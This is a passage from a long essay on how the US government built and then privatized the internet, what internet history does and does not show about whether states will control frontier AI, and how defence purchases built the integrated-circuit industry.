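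The government owned very little of the resulting network. By 1990, Kahin wrote, private companies owned the physical circuits and private organizations usually ran the networks. *Toward a Public Metanetwork* (Kahin and McConnell, 1992) adds that NSF did not dictate the internal policies of the regional networks it funded. But NSF did control the use of the backbone, which became the main source of conflict.

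### The ban on commercial traffic

NSF's founding law let it support computing mainly for research and education, so its "acceptable use policy" barred other traffic from the NSFNET backbone. Lexis, a legal database, could use NSFNET to serve law students but not Apple's lawyers. NSF trusted users to comply and did not inspect what they sent, and many broke the policy by sending personal email.

NSF recognized that the ban gave companies a reason to build their own networks. In 1988 Cerf persuaded the government to let MCI's commercial mail service connect for "experimental use", and other companies soon got the same permission. In 1989 two founders of New York's regional network started a company, PSI, to sell connections. PSI, UUNET and CERFnet agreed in February 1991 to exchange traffic at a shared point, the Commercial Internet eXchange (CIX). Their customers could then reach each other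 without using the federal backbone, so NSF's policy did not apply to that traffic.

But most universities and laboratories were on NSFNET, and one company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), had privileged access to them. Merit, IBM and MCI created ANS as a non-profit in September 1990 to run the NSFNET backbone for them. Stephen Wolff, the NSF official in charge, agreed in a letter that ANS could also sell connections to commercial users over the same physical lines. Neither NSF nor the partners announced this part of the deal, and competitors learned of it about a year later, after ANS had set up a for-profit subsidiary to sell access.

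CIX asked ANS to join, but ANS refused its standard terms. The refusal made commercial sense, since joining would have let competitors sell the access that only ANS could offer. At a House hearing in March 1992, PSI's chief executive, William Schrader, compared NSF's conduct to "giving a federal park to K-mart". ANS connected to CIX provisionally that June and joined formally in February 1994.

ANS claimed to have contributed twice as much to the backbone as NSF had. The journalist Gordon Cook examined ANS's tax documents and found that it had contributed 4% more than the government on the most generous reading, and had made a profit on a stricter one. In a letter, one NSF official had given ANS, a private firm, the exclusive right to sell access to the country's main research network. NSF's inspector general reported in 1993 that the agency had kept no proper record of its reasons and found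 no sign that anyone had reviewed the decision, but judged it consistent with NSF's general mission.

Congress settled the legal question in October 1992. Representative Rick Boucher had first proposed abolishing the use policy, but the final law let NSF carry other traffic if this would make the network more useful for research and education. Almost any new user could meet that condition.

### The shutdown of the backbone

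Wolff had distinguished commercialization, which meant letting businesses use the network and sell services on it, from privatization, which meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidizing it. The 1992 law dealt with commercialization, but NSF still had to find a way to withdraw without breaking the network.

NSF had hoped to give the regional networks money to buy backbone service from any company they chose. The regional networks said they weren't ready, and other federal agencies feared that data would stop reaching its destination reliably. NSF therefore extended Merit's agreement and redesigned the system. The first draft of the new design drew more than 240 pages of comments from industry, largely from companies worried that a few firms would get everything.

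The final plan, of May 1993, was for several commercial backbones to replace the federal one and exchange traffic at four access points. Sprint, MFS, Ameritech and Pacific Bell won the contracts to run these, so Merit and its partners did not simply inherit the national network. The regional networks all missed the October 1994 deadline for switching over, but they finished within the next six months, and NSF shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995. The number of networks it connected had grown from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000. In August 1996 NSF announced that it would also stop sponsoring the access points.

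| Network | Who paid | Who owned the long-distance lines | Who set the technical rules | Who could connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1969–83 | Pentagon | Mainly AT&T | ARPA and its contractors | Government users and approved contractors |
| MILNET, from 1983 | Pentagon | Mainly telephone companies | Pentagon | The military and its contractors |
| NSFNET, 1986–95 | NSF, Michigan, IBM and MCI | MCI and other carriers | NSF chose TCP/IP; volunteer engineers developed it | Research and education at first, and many businesses after 1992 |
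| Commercial internet, from 1995 | Customers | Private carriers | Volunteer engineers and equipment makers | Anyone who could pay |

Ownership of the lines hardly changed. The government gave up the power to decide who could use the backbone and stopped paying the fairly small bill for it.

### Why officials let it go

Officials had intended this outcome for years. A federal plan from May 1989 said industry would eventually "supplant the government" in supplying network services, and a Senate bill from the same period would have phased out the public network once commercial ones could serve researchers. Democrats and Republicans both favoured competition in telecommunications. They disagreed mainly about who should pay at the start. Senator Al Gore wanted public money for the first five years, while the Bush administration wanted private companies to fund it.

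Kesan and Shah point out that four telephone companies gave the Democratic Party a total of $90,000 on 21 December 1992, the day Gore said that private companies would build and pay for the "information highways". Despite the suspicious timing, the donations can't explain the policy, because NSF had already announced a new competition for the backbone in 1991, and the plans for private operation were even older.

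The case for privatization was also economic. Kahin's report warned that a free public backbone discouraged companies from investing in their own, because it took away their most likely customers. The government had recently reached a similar conclusion about telephones. According to Kahin and McConnell, it had run its own long-distance network for its offices since the 1960s, but in 1988 it gave AT&T and Sprint ten-year contracts to provide the service. Officials had decided that a network the government built for itself would always lag behind the best commercial ones.

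US officials do not seem to have thought they were giving up anything strategic. In 1992 Nico Habermann of NSF gave Congress reasons for the government to stay involved in networking. They concerned research, education and access for remote places, and none was about national security. NSF kept a fast experimental network for researchers, which MCI ran, and expected to buy ordinary network service like any other customer.

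Kesan and Shah think the government gave up more than it realized. It did not require large backbone companies to connect with smaller ones on fair terms, so the large ones could refuse. It also missed the chance to build better security and privacy into the system. Their criticism of the process is convincing, but their fears about competition now look somewhat overstated. Level 3 Communications, their example of a newcomer that the big companies shut out, later became one of the largest backbone companies.

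### What the state kept or took back

The US government kept control of one central part of the internet, the root of the domain name system, until 2016. The domain name system turns names such as "senate.gov" into numerical addresses, and the root is a small file that lists who is responsible for each ending, such as .com or .uk. Froomkin (2000) wrote that control of the root "provides singular power in cyberspace". For years Jon Postel, a researcher in California, maintained the file under government contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of other root servers to copy it from his computer instead of the government contractor's, and eight did. The White House objected, and Postel reversed the change within days.

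Later that year the administration turned to a new non-profit, ICANN, to manage the system. The Commerce Department kept the right to approve changes to the root, which it at first planned to give up within about two years but held until 1 October 2016. By then most users lived abroad. Kehl (2015) told a House committee that roughly 1.8 billion people had come online since 2004, the vast majority outside the United States. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had also made US oversight harder to defend. The department refused to hand its role to other governments, so the role went to a body in which governments share power with companies, engineers and users. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it.

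The US government still has some power over domain names. Network Solutions, the contractor that registered .com addresses, sold for $3.9 million in 1995 and was later worth $21 billion, an increase Kesan and Shah attribute to its government-granted monopoly. Its successor, Verisign, runs .com under an agreement with the Commerce Department that limits its prices. Because Verisign is American, a US court can also order it to redirect a .com address anywhere in the world.

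Wiretapping is a clearer case of the state regaining control. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, made telephone companies build their networks so that police with a warrant could listen in, but it exempted internet services. As telephone calls began to move onto the internet, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that develops the internet's technical standards, had to consider whether those standards should support wiretapping. The question seems to have come up in one of its own working groups rather than through a formal request from the US government.

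The IETF's leaders asked members whether refusing to support wiretapping in its standards would leave the job to others, and whether the IETF could do it more securely. The IETF decided against it after four months and thousands of messages, the journalist Declan McCullagh reported in *Thumbs Down on Net Wiretaps* (2000). *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000) explained that national laws differ too much for a worldwide standard to follow them, and that users were best served by connections with well-known security properties.

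The refusal did not stop governments for long. In October 2004 Cisco, a leading maker of network equipment, published its own design for intercepting internet traffic. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused, co-wrote the design. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the 1994 law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary network, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year. The companies that owned the networks had to comply even though the engineers had kept wiretapping out of the common standard.

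Intelligence agencies also obtained data through private companies. In 2006 a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, revealed that the company had copied internet traffic into a room in San Francisco used by the National Security Agency. Congress responded in 2008 by shielding companies from lawsuits over such help. Yahoo fought a secret order for its users' data in 2007 and 2008 but lost, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply. In these cases the state could take one decision away from the companies, whether to give it access to the data, and leave them to run everything else.

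Governments also have power over cables and switches because these have to be physically located somewhere. A company that wants to land an undersea cable in the United States needs a federal licence. In 2020 Google and Facebook gave up plans to use a cable to Hong Kong after security officials advised against approving it. The next year the communications regulator revoked the right of China Telecom's American subsidiary to operate in the country.

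### Did the government invent the internet?

In July 2012 President Obama said that government research had created the internet. The columnist Gordon Crovitz replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that this was a myth and gave most of the credit to Xerox. A Xerox laboratory had developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers within a building, and had joined networks together in the 1970s. Crovitz cited a history of the laboratory by Michael Hiltzik. Hiltzik answered that his book did not support Crovitz's argument and that the government had been behind the internet.

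Hiltzik has the better case. Xerox's researchers did important early work and influenced TCP/IP, but several had come from ARPA's projects, including Taylor, who had started the ARPANET. Xerox also kept its own system proprietary for years. Other private and cooperative networks grew up in the 1970s and 1980s, such as Telenet, BITNET for universities with IBM machines, and Usenet, which began on software from AT&T's Bell Labs. Many networks of the time worked only with one maker's equipment, and Kesan and Shah credit NSFNET and its choice of standards with joining them.

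Crovitz's objection is stronger against the idea that Americans developed the internet alone. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, came up with packet switching independently of Baran in 1965 and named the packet. His colleague Roger Scantlebury presented the work at a 1967 conference in Tennessee, where ARPA's Lawrence Roberts was describing plans for the ARPANET, and Roberts adopted some of the British ideas, including faster lines. In France, Louis Pouzin's CYCLADES network, which began working in 1973, relied on the computers at each end to make sure data arrived. Cerf and Kahn built TCP/IP on the same principle.

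But Davies and Pouzin also worked for their governments. Britain never funded the national network that Davies wanted, and France stopped funding CYCLADES in the late 1970s while its telephone authority built a rival system. Their work therefore weakens the American claim to have invented the internet, but it doesn't make the internet a private invention. The US government differed mostly in that it kept paying for longer and gave away its network protocols. A company selling its own network would have had little reason to do either.

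## What the internet's history can and cannot show about AI

People cite the internet's history to support at least four conclusions about AI: that governments will control it, that they may leave it to companies, that the public deserves a share of it, and that the lack of early public rules will have lasting effects. Some of these are predictions and others are opinions about what governments should do, so a good argument for one may not support the others.

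### Governments build strategic technologies, so they will control AI

1. The US government created most of the great strategic technologies of the past eighty years, including the internet.
2. Governments keep control of the strategic technologies they create.
3. AI is a strategic technology.
4. So governments will control AI.

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) supports the claim about the past, tracing nuclear weapons, space travel, stealth aircraft, personal computing and the internet to government projects or large amounts of public money. Buchanan and Collins both worked in the Biden White House, and neither concludes that the government will take over AI. Aschenbrenner comes closer to that conclusion, since his main precedent for a government AI project is the Manhattan Project.

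The internet is a poor example of governments keeping control of a strategic technology, because the US government created it and then gave most of it up. Even if creating a technology did give someone control of it, companies would keep control of AI, since they are the ones creating it. The case for a government takeover is stronger if it doesn't depend on who created AI. Herd's *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* appeals instead to the state's monopoly on force.

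### The government let the internet go, so it may leave AI to companies

1. The US government created the internet and could have kept it.
2. It left the internet to companies although it knew how valuable the technology was.
3. AI is similar in the respects that mattered to that decision.
4. So the government may leave AI to companies too.

Politicians usually offer the precedent of the internet as advice. In 1997 the Clinton White House published the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which acknowledged that government had helped to finance the early internet but credited companies with its expansion and said they should continue to lead. The *Framework* warned governments against new taxes, tariffs and licensing rules. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm opened a 2024 article against President Biden's AI policy by praising Clinton's approach.

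Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in remarks collected in the committee's *We Must Do Both* that Europe had killed its own technology industry by requiring approval in advance. As evidence, he noted that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. This is weak evidence, because exchange rates and faster American population growth explain a good part of the gap, and the EU's main law on online services, from 2000, barred member states from requiring prior approval.

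Cruz's remarks are more useful as a challenge to the strategic-value argument. He expects AI to be even more transformative than the internet and thinks losing to China would be devastating, yet he wants the government to regulate AI companies lightly. So a powerful official can fully accept AI's strategic value and still want companies to control it. If enough officials believe his version of the internet's history, it could affect AI policy even if it is wrong.

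### The public paid for the foundations, so it deserves a share

1. The public supplied something that AI could not have done without.
2. Whoever supplies an essential part of a product deserves some of the profits or some say in its use.
3. The public has had neither.
4. So the public should get a stake in the AI companies.

The journalist Diane Francis, in *Bernie's AI Fix*, points to research funding, citing a $4.5 million NSF grant to Stanford University in the mid-1990s that supported Larry Page and Sergey Brin's work on what became Google. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, points instead to training data. AI models learned from books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of people wrote, and Sanders says the companies mostly took this material without permission or payment. According to *Public ownership of AI* (Hajdari,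 2026), Altman and President Trump also want the public to have some stake, but Altman would not agree to the half that Sanders wants.

The internet is an awkward precedent for this argument. Taxpayers paid for the early network and got no shares in the companies that later ran it, so Francis also needs to claim that this was a mistake. That claim is debatable, because the public got the internet itself and tax revenue from the businesses built on it.

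Google is a good test case because Stanford, an outside institution, did get shares in the company. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own inventions that come out of federally funded research, so Stanford owned the patent on PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages. Stanford licensed the patent to Google in return for stock that it later sold for $336 million. The government kept little more than the right to use the invention for its own purposes. Congress could attach different terms to future grants, but past grants give the government no legal claim to a share of Google.

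Sanders's version avoids this problem, but people all over the world wrote the training data, so it isn't clear why the United States government should get half the stock. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) adds the practical objection that public ownership ties the public interest to the companies' profits and valuations. If every citizen received payments from a fund of AI shares, a safety rule that lowered the share price would also lower the payments.

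### Early public rules shaped the internet, so their absence will shape AI

1. Public bodies paid for the early internet, set many of its rules and stopped private companies from closing it off.
2. Those early decisions had large and lasting effects.
3. No public body has done the same for AI.
4. So the private decisions that companies are making now will shape AI for a long time.

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that private companies built AI's "foundational layer" (the training data and the basic models) before governments had thought about how to govern it. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) uses a similar history to answer people like Cruz. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T open its patents, and in 1969 IBM began to sell software separately from its computers. Telephone companies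 also had to carry other people's traffic on equal terms, which helped the ARPANET grow on AT&T's lines. On this account, rules made the internet open, so people who want AI to copy its success should not conclude that AI needs no rules.

The reply to Cruz is convincing, but the same examples count against the pessimistic conclusion about AI. AT&T and IBM were private companies with private technology. The settlement that opened AT&T's patents came eighty years after Bell's first telephone call, when the company was already enormous. Public rules can evidently arrive late and still matter a great deal. Fortune (2026) claims that every transformative communications technology in American history has gone through private consolidation at public cost, followed by delayed intervention. That pattern fits the telephone better than the internet, where government involvement came first, but it suggests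 that a slow government start on AI would not be unusual.

### The two technologies compared

All four arguments assume that AI resembles the internet in some respect. The table compares the internet at the time of the decisions that put it in private hands, roughly 1983 to 1995, with frontier AI in late 2026.

| | The internet, 1983–95 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First funder | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and other public bodies for early research; private investors for today's large models |
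| Direction of transfer | From the state to companies | From companies to the state, if it happens |
| Cost of entry | Low for anyone who wanted to connect a network; moderate for a national backbone | Very high for training a leading model; low for running an open one |
| Openness of the technical core | Published protocols that anyone could use free | Secret for the leading models; many slightly weaker models are open |
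| Visible military value at the time of the decision | Modest, and the military already had a separate network | High, and intelligence agencies already use the models |
| Foreign rivals | Friendly countries with research networks of their own | China, whose best models are months behind |
| Physical assets that a state can control | Cables and switches | Chips, data centres and power supplies |

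Most of the differences make AI a stronger candidate for state control than the internet was. Its military value is visible, and a hostile rival is close behind in developing it. The high cost of entry makes control easier by leaving the government only a few companies to deal with, but it also means that a takeover would be extremely expensive.

### A transfer in the opposite direction

When NSF shut down its backbone in 1995, estimates of the internet's value were still largely guesses. Two years later, the White House framework said that commerce on the internet could reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century". Private investors put far more than that into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Officials in the 1990s expected the internet to become a useful new market, not a military asset. The government therefore did not knowingly give up a great strategic asset, which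 removes most of the support for predicting that it will do so with AI.

The default outcome is also different. If NSF had done nothing, it would have had to keep paying for the network, and officials spent years planning how to withdraw. If governments do nothing about AI, the companies stay in charge. A government that wants control has to pass laws, find money and defend itself in court. Ordinary delay therefore helps to keep AI private, although it helped to keep the internet public for a while.

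In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described private leadership as one of the features that set AI apart. He noted that the government had taken an early and critical part in nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet. Buchanan and Collins explain that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use, so only a state would pay for them, whereas AI companies found customers quickly. AI work also suited the large cloud data centres that private companies already knew how to run. Investors therefore paid for AI on a scale that would once have needed a government.

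But Buchanan and Collins think private money is reaching its limits. They cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses, and argue that companies can't get it fast enough without government help on permits and power lines. Companies also need visas for foreign researchers and protection from foreign spies. Buchanan advises Anthropic, which would benefit from such help, but the needs are real. AI companies may come to need the US government more, unlike internet companies, which needed it less as the network grew. That would give officials a way to ask for access or influence without buying anything.

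The internet after 1995 is probably a better guide to AI than the handover itself. By about 2000 everyone could see that the internet was valuable, and private companies were running it, which is roughly where AI is today. The US government could have tried to take the internet back but never did. It took particular powers, such as those to wiretap, issue secret orders for data and license undersea cables. I count this as some evidence that governments will take particular decision rights over AI and leave the companies in private hands.

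The internet's history is only some evidence about AI, because internet companies seldom had anything that armed forces badly needed and could not get elsewhere. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, comes closest. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal cite Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use it for an attack, and ask whether one person or company should be able to undermine American policy in a major conflict. The Pentagon responded by signing contracts with SpaceX, including for a separate military service, and did not try to take the company over. A frontier AI company with no close competitor would be a harder case.

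### What public money bought in AI research

Sullivan went further in the interview *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, calling AI the first technology with profound security uses that the government "really had very little to do with". The claim is roughly right about the large models of the 2020s but wrong about the research behind them.

In the late 1950s the US Navy paid for the perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. In 1963 ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2.2 million for computing research that included its AI group, and it later supported AI laboratories at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. ARPA reduced its AI funding in the 1970s after disappointing results. From 1983 the agency, by then renamed DARPA, spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, which was meant to produce, among other things, a self-driving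 military vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. The programme missed most of its goals. The US Air Force also paid for early work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

In *Trust Issues* (2024), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that the military had less influence on modern AI than on the internet because for decades AI did not work. Military and corporate funders lost patience several times, and each time research money dried up for years in what is called an "AI winter".

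Some of the important public money came from Canada, which supported research on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, when few others took it seriously. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built the system that revived the field in 2012, and Google hired them the next year.

Public money paid for openly published research and trained many of the people whom companies later hired. Google researchers published the transformer, the design that most large language models use, in 2017, and private investors paid for the expensive later stages, including the data centres and the big training runs.

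The most important difference from the internet is that the government never bought anything like the NSFNET backbone for AI. NSF could ban commercial traffic because universities depended on a network that NSF partly paid for. No AI company has had to train its models on a government machine, so no agency has been able to set conditions in that way. AI did pass from the state to companies to some extent, through published papers and job offers, but no official ever decided to hand it over.

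In some recent programmes, the government depends on private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal found in 2024 that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computers and data, relied on AI companies to contribute computing power. They expected the energy department's main AI programme, which had a budget request of $455 million, to depend partly on private infrastructure too. They want the government to build its own data centres and models, and they cite the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on the state as a source of innovation. The history of the ARPANET is evidence that a state can start a technology, but it is weaker evidence that a state can catch up with companies that are already ahead and spending far more.

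### Does the internet's military origin matter?

Schneier and Sanders call the internet's military origin "a historical curiosity". The network went from a military project to an academic tool to a corporate marketplace, and they think each group shaped it in turn. They think AI has followed a similar path to corporate domination. They don't think this was inevitable, and they want democratic governments to build public models.

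Kim takes nearly the opposite view, writing that the state's early role "shaped everything about how the internet developed". In Kim's account, the Pentagon's research agency set the agenda and federal agencies defined the protocols, so the state still had access to the "levers" that governed how the internet worked even after commercialization. AI has no comparable layer designed by the state, so governments have lost both influence over the technology and the ability to see where it is going.

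Kim is right that the internet's design mattered, because the free protocols that ARPA and NSF promoted allowed thousands of separate networks to join. But Schneier and Sanders are right that its origin did not decide who would end up in charge, since the Pentagon started the network and companies came to sell advertising on it.

The claim about levers is harder to accept. The US government kept one lever, control over the root of the domain name system, until 2016. But it had no such control over the protocols, and it got its wiretaps through its ordinary legal power over companies and equipment on its territory. It has the same power over OpenAI and Anthropic, regardless of who paid for their first models.

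Kim's own proposal relies on this kind of power. Kim recommends the approach governments took to genetically modified crops in the 1990s. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to show that a product was safe, without building competing research programmes. If that worked for crops, a government can set terms for a technology it didn't build.

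The point about knowledge is stronger. ARPA's officials understood the ARPANET because they had ordered it. Governments today learn about new AI models mainly from the companies, and as Kim says, the companies often discover what a model can do only after training it. Early access under the June 2026 executive order gives officials some of this knowledge, but only once the model exists.

### The Collingridge dilemma

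In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, uses the domain name system as an example. When someone types in a web address, their computer requests the matching number from a server, often one that belongs to their internet provider. The original design sent these requests without encryption and had no way to check the answers. A government can therefore order providers to give a false answer, or none, and most people in the country will be unable to reach the site. A different design might have made censorship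 harder. It would have been easy to adopt in the early 1980s, when the internet was tiny, but hardly anyone worried about censorship then. Vermeer claims only that officials with other concerns might have made different trade-offs, not that more government control would have produced a better system.

The price of AI companies illustrates the dilemma. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then one of the world's leading AI companies, for a reported £400 million. Many governments could have afforded it, but few officials would have seen any reason to buy it. By 2026 the reasons were much clearer, but the leading companies were seeking valuations of around $1 trillion. This is a problem for Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts that governments will act once they see AI's value, because by then a takeover costs far more.

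A crash could change that by making the companies cheap after everyone had seen what they could do. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take them over if this happens.

The dilemma applies less to the models than to the companies. Schneier and Sanders note that a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. Each new model is a chance to change how companies train and test models, and the designers of the domain name system never had a similar chance. A government that waits five years could still impose new rules on the next model, but it would find it much harder to change who owns the data centres or which companies the rest of the economy depends on.

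### RAND's comparison with four technologies

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asked which characteristics had made different kinds of governance work. The first four columns below give Vermeer's answers, and the last applies the same tests to frontier AI in late 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
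|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes at the frontier; lower a few months behind it |
| Physical assets that a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for training; hardly any for copies of a finished model |

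Vermeer's conclusions depend on how dangerous AI is and how hard it is to build. If AI poses serious risks, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, then a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might be a suitable way to govern it. If it poses minimal risks, governments could follow the internet's example by funding promising research and leaving most of the rules to private bodies. If it is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer prefers the approach that biologists took to genetic engineering, in which researchers and trusted scientific institutions agree on limits. In that case, Vermeer also warns against copying American policy on encryption, which hurt American companies while trying to restrict software that people could easily spread.

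These are recommendations about what would work, and a government may well choose something that doesn't. Vermeer also picked the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so they aren't evidence of how often states take control of new technologies. None of the four criteria in the table concerns who built the technology or who is paying for it, though these may matter as much as the risks when a government decides whether to take over a company.

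By late 2026, the most advanced AI no longer met the condition for following the internet's example, which is that the technology poses minimal risk. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the US government temporarily restricted Fable 5. Many everyday uses of AI, such as translating a menu, can still fairly be called minimal-risk, and Vermeer's approach allows different rules for different kinds of AI.

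The conditions for the nuclear approach are only partly met. The risks are serious, governments can monitor data centres and restrict chip exports, and training a leading model takes enormous resources. But using a model may not require such resources. Schneier and Sanders report that open and Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, and that people can run the smaller open models on a laptop. An ability to find software flaws that only one closely watched company has in the spring might therefore be available to almost anyone by the following year.

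Vermeer also puts great weight on agreement about the risks, which is still missing. In 2024 Vermeer found the scenarios for an AI catastrophe much less detailed than those for nuclear war. The danger from hacking has since become more concrete, but people still disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control. An international agency would need rival states to agree on what it was supposed to prevent.

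The short lead of the best models is probably the most important of these facts for a government that wants control. A few months is often enough time to repair the flaws that a new model can find, so early access and a say over release are useful. The short lead also makes ownership less useful, because a government that nationalized every leading American company would still have to deal with the models it did not own. The United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself after 1945, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb within four years. Vermeer suspects that a monopoly on frontier AI would be just as unrealistic.

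## How defence contracts built technology companies

For a few years, the US government was almost the only customer for integrated circuits, though it had not invented them and did not own the companies that made them. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the connections between them. Military and space programmes bought chips when they were too expensive for nearly everyone else, which helped create an industry that soon depended little on government purchases.

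### How buying builds an industry

Military support usually begins with research and engineering contracts, though the basic invention may come from elsewhere. The transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which wanted a better switch for telephone exchanges. Slomovic (1988) recounts in *Anteing Up* that Bell Labs feared the military would classify the transistor, and told the military about it only a week before the public announcement. Military money quickly followed, much of it for learning how to mass-produce transistors. In 1956 the Army Signal Corps put $14 million into engineering to improve production at twelve companies, which paid for the factories and equipment themselves.

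The prospect of sales seems to have mattered more than research money, at least for new companies. In 1959 new companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors, the materials used in transistors and chips, but made 63% of the industry's sales. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, compares the hope of a large military order to a prize. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 with the company's own money. The army, navy and air force were each paying for other ways to shrink electronics, and Kilby's circuit did not fit any of their programmes. But they would clearly buy a good solution, and the air force soon gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop the circuit.

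The government then buys the product while it is still expensive. Most private customers doubted that chips were worth the price. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use them in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the air force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Size, weight and reliability matter far more in a rocket than in an office. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a demonstration computer for the air force in which 587 chips replaced 8,500 transistors and other parts.

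The laboratory designing the Apollo computer paid $43.50 each for its first 100 Fairchild chips in February 1962. Two months later it paid $29.10 each for another 200, according to EEJournal. It had also ordered 64 hand-built devices from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each, and was still waiting for them while Fairchild delivered from stock. The Apollo project eventually needed 200,000 Fairchild chips, by the Computer History Museum's count.

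Large orders reduce costs because manufacturers learn from making the product. Early chip factories threw away many faulty chips, but they learned to waste fewer. Mowery cites an estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number ever made doubled. The government also paid in instalments as work progressed, which helped small companies with little cash.

The military usually wanted a "second source", meaning another company that could make an identical part, so suppliers had to share designs and some manufacturing knowledge with competitors. This protected the military if one supplier failed, and it helped new companies enter the business.

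Eventually the product becomes cheap enough for civilian customers. Scientific Data Systems, a new company, shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. IBM did not ship one until 1969. As civilian orders grow, manufacturers start designing for civilian customers first, and the military loses influence over what they make.

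### The integrated circuit in numbers

The economist John Tilton collected yearly figures for the US chip market in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The federal purchases include those by NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the military, and he partly estimated them for 1962 to 1964. Dividing total sales by the average price gives the approximate number of chips sold.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Average price | Chips sold (million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share | Other buyers ($ million) |
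|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 0.08 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 0.5 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 2.2 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 9.5 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 29 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 69 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 134 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Federal spending on chips rose every year, from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968. At average prices, that bought about 80,000 chips in the first year and 49 million in the last. The government lost its dominant position because other customers' spending grew much faster. Total sales grew 78-fold while federal spending grew about 29-fold, so the federal share fell from 100% to 37%.

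The table also fits the estimate of how costs fall with experience. Between the end of 1962 and the end of 1968, the total number of chips ever made doubled about eleven and a half times and the average price fell by 95%, or about 23% per doubling. Prices can differ from costs, and the chips of 1968 did more than those of 1962, so the real improvement was probably larger.

Other sources give different shares. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military share for 1964 at about 65%, well below Tilton's 85% for the whole government. A table in Mowery puts the government's share at 55% in 1965, where Tilton has 72%. But American Affairs describes the defence department and NASA as almost the only customers for the first four years of production. The sources agree that the share began very high and fell quickly. By 1978 it was down to 10%, according to Mowery.

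The share of integrated circuits used by military and space programmes fell faster than people in the industry expected. In 1964 Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor business and had worked out how to manufacture the circuits, thought these programmes might still use 55% of them in 1970. Their share was already below that by 1966.

### When the military became a minor customer

By the 1970s, chips made to military specifications often lagged behind commercial ones. The military chips had to survive heat, vibration and radiation, and suppliers had to keep making the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Military orders were also unpredictable. Many companies decided the business was not worth the trouble.

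The Pentagon tried to regain its lead with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which began around 1980. The programme was supposed to take six years and cost about $200 million, but it took ten and cost nearly $900 million. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to take part, partly because security rules might have stopped them from selling the resulting technology to civilians. Slomovic found in 1988 that only one aircraft, a version of the F-111, was receiving new equipment with the programme's chips. At the time, Intel was about to release a commercial chip with more than a million transistors.

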